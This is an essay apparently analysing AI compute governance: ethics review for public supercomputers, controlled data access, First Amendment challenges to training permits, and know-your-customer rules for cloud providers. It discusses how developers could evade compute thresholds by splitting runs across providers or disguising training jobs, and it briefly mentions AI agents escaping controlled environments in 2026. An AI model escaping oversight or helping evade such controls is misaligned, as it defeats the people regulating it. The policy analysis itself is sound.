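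The task force recommended an ethics board of six to eight members, with experts in privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and ethics. The board would help the operating organisation write criteria for judging research proposals. The organisation would submit the criteria to a government steering committee and then publish them. Every user would complete training before getting access and repeat it each year. The operators would quarantine datasets with legal or ethical problems, and archive retired datasets so that researchers could study their biases.

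For security, the task force adopted the Five Safes, a framework that data archives use. Reviewers approve the project and the people on it. Users sign security agreements and work in a controlled setting, on data that the operator has protected against re-identification. The operator then checks what leaves the system. The task force would have divided the resource into an open zone, suitable for classrooms, and a secure zone for material such as health records and sensitive government data.

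The task force said who should write the ethical criteria but left the hardest part, writing them, to others. It framed the criteria around privacy and civil rights, yet a proposal to train a model that could help design a pathogen might raise no privacy problem. The board could perhaps have interpreted its remit broadly enough to cover such a proposal, but applicants would have had little warning that it might.

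### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University had by then tried tying research grants to an ethics review. American universities already have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but these boards do not usually consider harm to society at large, and much AI research has no human subjects. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes how a group at Stanford set up a second panel to fill this gap and made it part of a major AI grant programme there.

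The applicant writes a statement on the risks the project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and commits to ways of reducing them. The funder releases the money once a panel of faculty from several disciplines is satisfied with the statement. If the panel has concerns, it discusses them with the researchers, sometimes more than once, until they agree on changes. In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the founders call the process a "gate to funding". They tied the review to funding because researchers can start and publish an AI project without passing any ethics board, but nearly always need a grant.

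In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to include affected people in the research plan, dual use (a civilian tool that someone could use to cause harm) and unrepresentative data. When the organisers surveyed researchers afterwards, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all said they would submit future projects.

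The survey was small, and the margin of error on the 58 percent runs from 37 to 77. The researchers were also reporting on a process that their colleagues ran and their grants depended on. The survey is still better evidence than most ethics reviews can offer, and it contradicts the prediction that scientists would not tolerate such a panel, but it can't show that the changes reduced any harm. Stanford kept the system going, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring it for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI.

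A public computing programme could easily copy the design, because it too controls something researchers need before they can start. The drawback would be the time reviewers spend. A faculty panel can manage forty-one proposals, but a national resource would receive thousands, and most would ask for too little computing to justify a discussion.

### Controlled data

Some datasets have required this kind of review for longer than most AI programmes have. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps genetic data from research volunteers in controlled-access databases. A scientist applies together with an official of their institution and describes the planned use. A committee of federal staff then checks the plan against what the volunteers consented to. For example, someone who gave DNA for research on diabetes may not have agreed to a study of ancestry. Any number of people can use the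 same file, so the committee doesn't rank projects against each other. Approved users promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on, and they have to renew their approval regularly.

These terms did not fully cover generative AI, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. A user could keep the promise not to share the files and still leak parts of them by publishing a model. In 2025 NIH therefore told approved users not to share generative models trained on controlled genetic data or keep them after the project ended. Public computing programmes rarely restrict models in this way, and often encourage users to publish what they make.

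Also in 2025, NIH closed these databases to institutions in China, Russia and four other countries. Unlike the nationality exclusion of 1985, this one depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can still apply, while an American working at an institute in Shanghai cannot.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will require a permit for the reuse of health records. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body, which will normally have three months to decide and can take three more. The permitted purposes include training and testing AI systems, but not advertising or setting someone's insurance premium. Permit holders will have to work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal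 data.

To an applicant, the European permits look like the NIH system, but their legal basis is different. NIH sets terms for a collection that it runs. The EU acts as a regulator, because its regulation also requires private hospitals and companies to provide data they hold and forbids reuse on other terms within its scheme. An applicant refused a permit therefore has stronger rights to reasons and a remedy than an unsuccessful applicant for supercomputer time.

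Biologists have begun to ask whether access to some data should be controlled because of what a model could learn from it, even when the data reveals nothing about any person. A proposal published in Science in early 2026 would sort biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover a small share, such as measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Users of that data would have to pass identity checks and work in secure environments.

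The argument for controlling access to data is that a developer can't easily train a model to predict something without examples of it. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, applied this idea by leaving viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by giving the published model a modest amount of viral data. Leaving data out of one model therefore achieves little if anyone can download the same data and add it back. This supports controls on the data itself, but only on new data, because nobody can recall the viral sequences that scientists have been posting in public archives for decades.

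### Delay, favouritism, nationality and chilled research

Delay is the most common complaint, and it is a serious problem when competitions are annual. A team that has its idea just after an INCITE deadline waits almost a year to apply and then about six months for its hours to begin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months. At that rate, the job would need only a quarter of the computing by the time the team could start. The NAIRR plan and the European AI Factories both include small, fast allocations, which reduce the delay but don't help a team whose first experiment is large.

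Favouritism is harder to disprove. The people qualified to judge a proposal tend to be the applicant's friends or rivals, and officials who hand out an agency's share have wide discretion. Politics can also influence decisions. By 1985 some 2,100 senior scientists had signed petitions refusing to work on Reagan's missile-defence programme, and Physics Today remarked that three of the universities with new supercomputers were centres of that protest. It offered no proof that the protest had influenced the proposed limits, but a researcher could reasonably have wondered whether it had. The NAIRR Task Force wanted open calls for members of its advisory boards, attention to conflicts of interest, and a public register of projects. A register that shows who received computing time would be more useful against favouritism if it also showed, without names, how many proposals the reviewers turned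 down and why.

The case against nationality rules has changed little since 1985. They exclude many harmless people to stop a few, and a government with evidence against an individual can refuse a visa. But refusing a visa doesn't stop someone who logs in from another continent. This was already a weakness in the 1980s, when the State Department papers raised concerns about remote terminals. For remote users, a check on access to the machine may be the only one. A rule based on the institution's location, like the NIH rule, fits that risk better than one based on citizenship, although it is easier to evade through a partner elsewhere.

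Review may also discourage some scientists from applying. Surveys such as Stanford's cannot detect this, because they reach only people who applied. Researchers who are refused can buy time from a commercial cloud, as they could from Boeing in 1985, but this is more practical for a company than for a graduate student. The Constitution limits the conditions that a government may attach to a benefit, so an agency could not reject projects just because it disliked their conclusions.

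### How much of a frontier run public machines could supply

Public allocations are far smaller than the 69 million H100 chip-hours that a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the task force's $1,000 starter award would buy 500 chip-hours, or 1/138,000 of such a run. An award of 50,000 chip-hours, which counts as large in the European AI Factories, is about 1/1,400 of the run.

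Even a whole public supercomputer would take months to complete a frontier training run. Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips about as fast as an H100, would need almost 18 months if its operators gave every chip to a single project. Jupiter, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 chips and would need four months. A committee is unlikely to give one team a whole national facility for that long, and a developer that could afford to buy computing power elsewhere would have little reason to ask. The checks in these programmes therefore cover academic work, small models and the fine-tuning of models that others have trained, but almost no frontier training.

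The Genesis Mission could change that. In October 2025 the Energy Department and Nvidia announced plans for a machine at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each considerably faster than an H100. A third of the machine would be more than enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the department would have to decide who got time on it.

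## The encryption cases and the free-speech objection

A state can regulate a data centre fairly easily as long as courts regard training a model as ordinary business. If training is speech, the First Amendment applies, and the government has to justify its rule with more than a guess at the legislature's purpose. Lawyers who argue that training is speech usually start with the cases of Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, two academics whom the government told in the 1990s that they needed an export licence to put encryption programs online.

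### Film censors and prior restraint

Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication. A censor can quietly suppress a work before the public sees it, without having to persuade a jury as a prosecutor would. Authors who depend on the censor's approval may also cut things they were entitled to say. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee was to prevent such restraints.

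The rules for licensing speech come from a dispute over a film. Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. In 1962 a Baltimore theatre owner, Ronald Freedman, refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film was unobjectionable and Freedman wanted a test case. Maryland convicted him for showing it.

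In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It allowed film licensing, but only with safeguards, none of which Maryland provided. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any ban before a court rules must be as short as sound procedure allows, and the court must then decide promptly. In the passage reproduced by FindLaw, the justices objected that the exhibitor had to bring the lawsuit himself and could not show the film in the meantime, however long the case took. Three years later, the Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before the city went to court.

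### Snuffle and a course website

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations and in two C programs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the paper, the programs or his plain-English instructions. He sued in February 1995.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged that department's rules too. Anyone could send a printed book of encryption code abroad without a licence, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Posting code on the internet counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. Officials asked whether each export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but could refer the case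 to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who was turned down could not go to court.

Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court in northern California ruled for Bernstein in 1997, objecting that the rules treated encryption differently from other software. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and lost two to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, much as economists use graphs. The government had argued that code also makes a machine do something. Fletcher answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this could not give officials the power to license talking.

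Fletcher then applied the safeguards from *Freedman* and found the export rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint because they had no firm deadline, no judicial review and no real criteria. The judges also declined to rewrite the rules line by line to save the valid parts, so anyone who drafts a broad licensing rule risks losing all of it. But Fletcher kept the holding narrow, writing that much software is surely not expressive. She ruled only on source code, not on object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

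Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to discuss ideas, but he thought that most people who export encryption code want to encrypt their messages, and that a rule about such a tool regulates conduct. He would have let Bernstein challenge how the rules applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone. A company training a commercial model looks more like the typical exporter Nelson described than like Bernstein.

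The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the appeal before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. In 2003 she ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing to sue. Lawyers can still quote Fletcher's reasoning, but no court has to follow it, even in the western states.

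Peter Junger's case produced the ruling that still stands as precedent. Junger taught law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code.

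In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Courts consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the test the judges described, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it. Because the encryption rules had just changed, the judges returned the case to the trial court without applying the test.

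The ACLU, whose Ohio foundation represented Junger, called the decision the first of its kind from a federal appeals court in its statement *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. That is true only because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its own decision. *Junger* binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

Elsewhere, judges have often accepted that code can be speech and upheld the regulation anyway, so that finding does not reliably predict the outcome. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) collects examples, including the failed free-speech defence of an engineer charged with exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

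### Permits that do not depend on the message

Some permits affect speech without requiring an official to judge its content. Chicago's Park District required one for any park event of more than 50 people. It refused some applications for rallies in favour of legalising marijuana, and the organisers argued that the permit system had to include the *Freedman* safeguards.

All nine justices rejected a free-speech challenge to Chicago's park permit rules in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Thomas v. Chicago Park Dist* (2002) quotes the Court's explanation that none of the grounds for refusing a permit concerned the content of speech; they concerned matters such as double bookings, unpaid damage and danger to people in the park. But the Court still required adequate standards and effective judicial review, because an official with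 too much discretion can favour the groups he likes. Chicago had to decide within 28 days and give reasons for a refusal.

The Court had taken a middle course in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licences for sex shops and similar businesses. Justice O'Connor's plurality opinion required a deadline for the licensing decision and prompt access to a court. It did not require the city to start the lawsuit, on the grounds that a business that needs a licence to operate has enough reason to sue.

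| Case | What the official had to judge | What the law had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| *Freedman* | Whether a film was fit to show | Short deadline, prompt court decision, burden of suing and of proof on the censor |
| *FW/PBS* | Whether a sex-related business qualified to open | Deadline and prompt access to a court |
| *Thomas* | Whether a large event could use a park | Adequate standards and effective judicial review |

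A rule for training runs could fall under any of these, depending on its criteria. A review that checks only the size of the run and the security of the building closely resembles the park permit, while refusing a run because of what the model might tell people about an election is the same kind of decision a film censor makes.

### Ink, paper and a closed bookshop

Chips are not speech, and Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment. This does not settle the free-speech objection, because a government could also silence a newspaper by cutting off its supply of paper.

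Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Minneapolis Star* (1983), although it found no sign that Minnesota meant to punish anyone. The Court objected that the state had singled out the press, and a few large publishers in particular, when it could have raised the money by taxing businesses generally.

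In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because an investigator had seen prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court allowed the closure because the prostitution was not a form of expression, the law applied to every kind of building, and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere.

A limit on chip capacity that treats weather forecasting, drug design and language models alike resembles the law in *Arcara*. Most training thresholds are narrower, since they apply only to AI models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP also resembles Minnesota's $100,000 exemption, because it leaves only a handful of large companies subject to the rule. If very large runs are more dangerous, the government has a better reason for the threshold than Minnesota had for its exemption, but it would need evidence of that danger.

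The Supreme Court has said that a newspaper cannot challenge an ordinary building-permit law as a prior restraint, even if it needs a permit for a printing plant. The Ninth Circuit explained in Bernstein's case that such a law gives officials only occasional chances to punish a paper they dislike. A frontier developer, by contrast, would return to the same agency for every large run. Encryption vendors in the 1990s told the National Research Council that they had a considerable incentive to keep their complaints about export controls to themselves, because they were at the regulators' mercy. A developer waiting for a training permit would have a similar incentive.

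### Whether training expresses anything

The comparison with ink works only if training is part of making speech. Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both work at organisations concerned with risks from AI. They call government approval of AI models a sound policy, so their concessions to the other side carry some weight.

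Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them, and teach them in graduate courses. A company's private code may get less protection than an academic's. They think the amendment likely does not protect a model's weights (its parameters), because weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They compare weights to object code and write that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection, but Fletcher's opinion made no such ruling. The comparison is still sensible, though it has less legal support than they suggest.

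They argue that developing a language model is not an expressive activity "under the hood". Peter Salib, a law professor, goes further in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that even a model's outputs are not speech because no person means to communicate them. If he is right, training a model is building a machine, and requiring a permit for it raises no more of a free-speech problem than requiring one for a turbine.

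The best argument on the other side comes from *Is Data Speech?* (2014), in which Jane Bambauer, also a law professor, argued that the First Amendment protects the creation of knowledge, so a law designed to stop people learning from data needs a strong justification. She was writing about privacy rules, but her argument would also cover AI training, which extracts patterns from data, whether or not anyone can read the result. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar whom Mark and Scher cite, stresses the rights of listeners, which are the reason the law protects the words of foreign propagandists and the dead. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, and a developer could then argue that training the model is like building a printing press.

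Developers also make choices that look editorial, such as which questions a model should refuse and what tone it should take. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as expression. However, developers make many of their choices about refusals and tone during fine-tuning, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP mainly covers pre-training, where their claim to be expressing something is weakest.

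The judges in two recent AI cases did not have to decide whether training is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her teenage son's death, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. That August a judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds, but that case concerned what people publish with AI tools.

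### Classifying AI research

A government that wanted to stop dangerous methods from spreading might classify AI research instead of limiting training runs. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing such a scheme would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a direct ban on publication, which courts almost never allow. They apply a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under that test, the government can block publication only if it would threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

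The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from printing an article that purported to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

Mark and Scher doubt that AI research would meet the test. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no demonstration that AI could cause comparable destruction. The agents that escaped from controlled environments in 2026 give the government more evidence, but it would still have to show that a particular paper would cause such harm immediately.

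An access review avoids most of this difficulty, because a developer that cannot start a training run can still publish its algorithm and explain why it thinks the agency is wrong.

### An identity check, a reporting duty and a training permit

The design safest from a First Amendment challenge is a statute requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes visitors to pornographic websites prove their age, and applied only intermediate scrutiny although adults have a right to the material. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that required the app's Chinese parent company to sell it or have it banned in the United States. Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, so a foreign customer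 turned away by an American cloud company would struggle even to raise a free-speech claim.

An American customer might object to an identity check on the ground that the Constitution protects anonymous speech, which Fletcher mentioned in her closing comments. But a cloud company already has to know who will pay the bill for training a frontier model. The check becomes vulnerable to a free-speech challenge if customers must also say what the model is for and an official can refuse purposes he dislikes.

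A duty to report large runs doesn't stop anyone from training, so *Freedman* is barely relevant. The objection would instead be that the duty compels speech. The Ninth Circuit accepted that objection in 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Chip counts and dates are much less contentious. In March 2026 a federal judge in California declined to suspend a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law partly on free-speech grounds. A reporting duty is most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge where it makes a company give an opinion, for example on whether its model could mislead voters.

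The training permit that some of the 2026 bills in Congress would require carries the most legal risk. A law that let an agency refuse any run not "consistent with public safety" would repeat the wording that made the encryption rules fail in court. Listing the required security measures would greatly reduce the risk, as would a firm deadline and a right to go to court. The deadline would be hard to set, because 57 days, which was too long for reviewing a film, is nearly two-thirds of a 90-day training run but may be too short to review one carefully. A few states have also enacted right-to-compute statutes, which could give developers an argument that does not depend on the First Amendment.

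The burden of proof is a harder problem. Mark and Scher want developers to make a case that a model is safe before development starts, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine. But one of the safeguards they list for licensing speech is that the government must justify a refusal, and an agency cannot easily do both. If courts applied *Freedman* in full, the agency would have to show that a model nobody has trained yet is dangerous, and the developer would not have to prove anything. Supporters of permits therefore need judges to treat the scheme as a business licence or a park permit.

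That depends on the agency not reviewing content. Mark and Scher concede that tests for dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for a biological weapon, examine text, and that a court may call them content-based. The government would then face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. They think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution. Before a training run there is no text to test, so a permit decision made at that stage is easier to defend in court, though it is a less reliable way to judge danger.

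## Identity checks and training reports, 2021 to 2025

The federal government's first approach was to try to require cloud companies to identify their customers, which is also the design least exposed to a free-speech challenge. The effort began in January 2021 as a measure against hackers. President Biden extended it to AI training by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

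### Foreign cloud customers

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) reported that observers took it as a response to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers infected a company's software and reached government agencies through it. According to the order's text, in the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), foreign hackers worked from rented American servers, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before officials could get it through legal process. Resellers, who rent capacity from an American company and rent it out again, made the hackers harder to trace.

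The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for "infrastructure as a service", meaning servers, storage and networks that customers rent to run their own software. A provider would have to verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account. It would also have to keep the customer's name, address, national identification number and payment details, and the internet address and time of each login. The rules would cover free trials and even the smallest virtual servers.

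Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts if it found that a foreign person had a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking, or that a country had a significant number of such people. Officials would first have to consider whether doing so would put American providers at a competitive disadvantage.

An order like this binds only officials until an agency turns it into a rule for cloud companies. The Commerce Department was supposed to propose that rule within 180 days. It asked for public comments in September 2021 but didn't publish a proposal until January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

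### The 2023 order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing or planning to develop the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model.

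The threshold for models was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its chips sat in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second each, about 100,000 H100s would reach that speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

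The interim test in the Federal Register (2023) covered a foreign customer's training run only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the size threshold. A foreign developer that rented a cluster of 40,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% utilisation, would have crossed the first threshold but not the second, so the provider would have had nothing to report. Commerce could revise the test, and would have needed to do so to cover such runs.

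### Two proposed rules and a revocation

Commerce combined the two orders in one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024. It would require every American provider of rented infrastructure to run a written customer identification programme, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) likened to those banks have long had. Providers would have to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days of learning about it.

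Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) notes that the proposal did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and that Commerce asked which security practices should qualify a company for an exemption. Leaving out subsidiaries spared them conflicts with local privacy law, but it also meant customers could avoid the check by using a subsidiary.

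On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a second rule, for American companies that train models or own clusters. Every quarter they would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months, and of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second. BIS would then send each company questions about its safety tests and security. The proposal raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds. A company could not avoid the duty by using its own data centre, because the duty fell on whoever did the training.

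Commerce had finalised neither rule when Biden left office. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy.

President Trump left his 2021 order in place. It rests on a national emergency over foreign hacking, which a presidential message to the Congress that first met in January 2025, printed as *House Document 119-13*, describes as continuing. The Commerce Department is therefore still instructed to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but providers have no duty under the order unless Commerce issues a final rule. The 2023 order's requirement to report large training runs no longer applies. Federal requirements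 for providers to check their customers now come mainly from export rules.

### What the industry objected to

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce it had "grave concerns" about the January 2024 proposal. It predicted that the proposal would harm a wide range of companies, the privacy of internet users around the world and, ultimately, national security. An industry panel that advises the president on telecommunications had criticised the plan on similar grounds in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, the critics argued that the checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive.

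There are good objections to checking every account. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have to prove who they are too. A small hosting company that rents out servers for a few dollars a month would need a version of the same procedure as Amazon. A hacker with a stolen passport and credit card might still pass the check. If honest foreign customers moved to providers outside the United States, American investigators would have less to look at.

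The objections carry much less weight against the reports on AI training. A customer that wants tens of thousands of linked chips has to negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and the sales team has its own reasons to find out who will pay, so the customer cannot simply sign up with a stolen card. Heim and colleagues defended only the part about frontier AI and took no position on the general rule. Commerce had put both in one proposal, so the training reports drew opposition that applied mainly to the general rule.

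### A bank-style check for very large customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only customers who used about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. That is roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, or 14 million H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Providers could tell from their billing records when a customer was approaching the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about 7 million and 11 million chip-hours. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

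The check copies the one banks run on their customers. The customer shows proof of incorporation, names its directors and identifies its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or hold at least a quarter of it. It also describes in general terms what it wants the compute for. The provider checks these details against government registries and sanctions lists, and monitors for use that doesn't match the description. It reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for example because the source of their money is unclear or they want far more compute than today's best models needed. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

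Egan and Heim would have required a licence only for sales of above-threshold compute to organisations on the US government's export blacklist. They opposed an outright ban on Chinese customers, arguing that it would push Chinese developers to build up their own industry or rent elsewhere. They also argued that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas a company can't take back a chip it has exported.

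The history of bank regulation gives reasons for caution. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting and evasion then both rose sharply. Customers avoided reports on cash transactions of more than $10,000 by splitting them into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. A compute scheme would cost a small fraction of that because few customers rent on this scale, but regulators would not be any more willing to issue fines as a result.

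Shell companies are a harder problem now than when Egan and Heim wrote. They were counting on a law that would require most companies to tell the Treasury who owned them from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud provider would now have to establish the real owner of a Delaware company without that help, and the spot checks Egan and Heim suggest as an extra would become essential.

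In their 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles: keeping models secure against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Of these, the 2023 order covered only part, making providers keep records and report on foreign customers. It did not let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. Heim and colleagues would extend record-keeping to American customers. A provider could then refuse to start a very large job until the developer showed that it had notified the government.

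### What a provider can measure and what it has to infer

Providers have good evidence on some of the questions a regulator would ask and almost none on others.

| Question | Evidence the provider has | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Identity documents, payment details, internet addresses | Good after a thorough check, though customers can fake much of it |
| How many chips, and for how long? | Billing records | Very good; customers can hardly alter them |
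| How large could a run have been? | Chip-hours multiplied by chip speed | A firm upper limit |
| Was the job a training run? | Power use, traffic between chips, how busy the chips were | An inference, which a customer can try to defeat |
| What data and safety tests did the developer use? | None without access to the customer's code or data | Not verifiable today |

The upper limit is most useful for clearing customers. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days. Even if every chip ran at full speed, the total would be 3.9 × 10^25 operations, or about twice that with the faster, less precise 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use. Both totals are below 10^26, so the provider can tell without inspecting the customer's work that the customer cannot have trained a model with that many operations.

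A total above the threshold proves much less, because the customer may have divided it among many jobs. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as its final training run. The estimate also depends on the speed a provider assumes for each chip. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This implies a peak speed of 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, compared with the usual figure of 10^15.

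A provider can examine chip use and network traffic to decide whether a job is a training run. Frontier training tends to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns but have little contact with the internet, whereas a finished model serving the public exchanges messages with users all day. Heim and colleagues cite a test in which a classifier trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

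That is encouraging, but the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and none of the jobs was disguised. A classifier with a 5% error rate would also raise many false alarms. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were frontier training runs, it would correctly flag nine or ten of them and falsely flag about 50 others. Heim and colleagues therefore want customers to declare what they are doing, classifiers to check the declarations, and people to follow up on doubtful cases. A customer could still disguise a job, for example by changing how its chips communicate, but this would probably slow the job down.

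Later work has looked for evidence that depends less on inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with a rule on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Such devices might let an inspector confirm facts about a computing job without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them, so a rule written today would have to rely on billing records and declarations.

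### Ways around a compute threshold

A duty that applies only to sales of cloud services does not cover developers that own their chips. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), examined 500 systems and found that companies' share of total computing performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The rule proposed in September 2024 would have covered these machines by requiring their owners to report. But the government would have been relying on companies' own reports, with no separate provider whose bills could confirm them.

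A developer could split a training run among providers to stay below the reporting threshold, much as bank customers split deposits to avoid reports, a practice called structuring. It might train for a month on one company's chips, then copy the half-trained model to a second company and continue there, so that its computing use at neither company reaches the threshold. Heim and colleagues propose that providers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer using 30,000 chips at once would warrant questions even if it left after 30 days. Providers could also share information about customers, but antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask for official guidance or legislation first.

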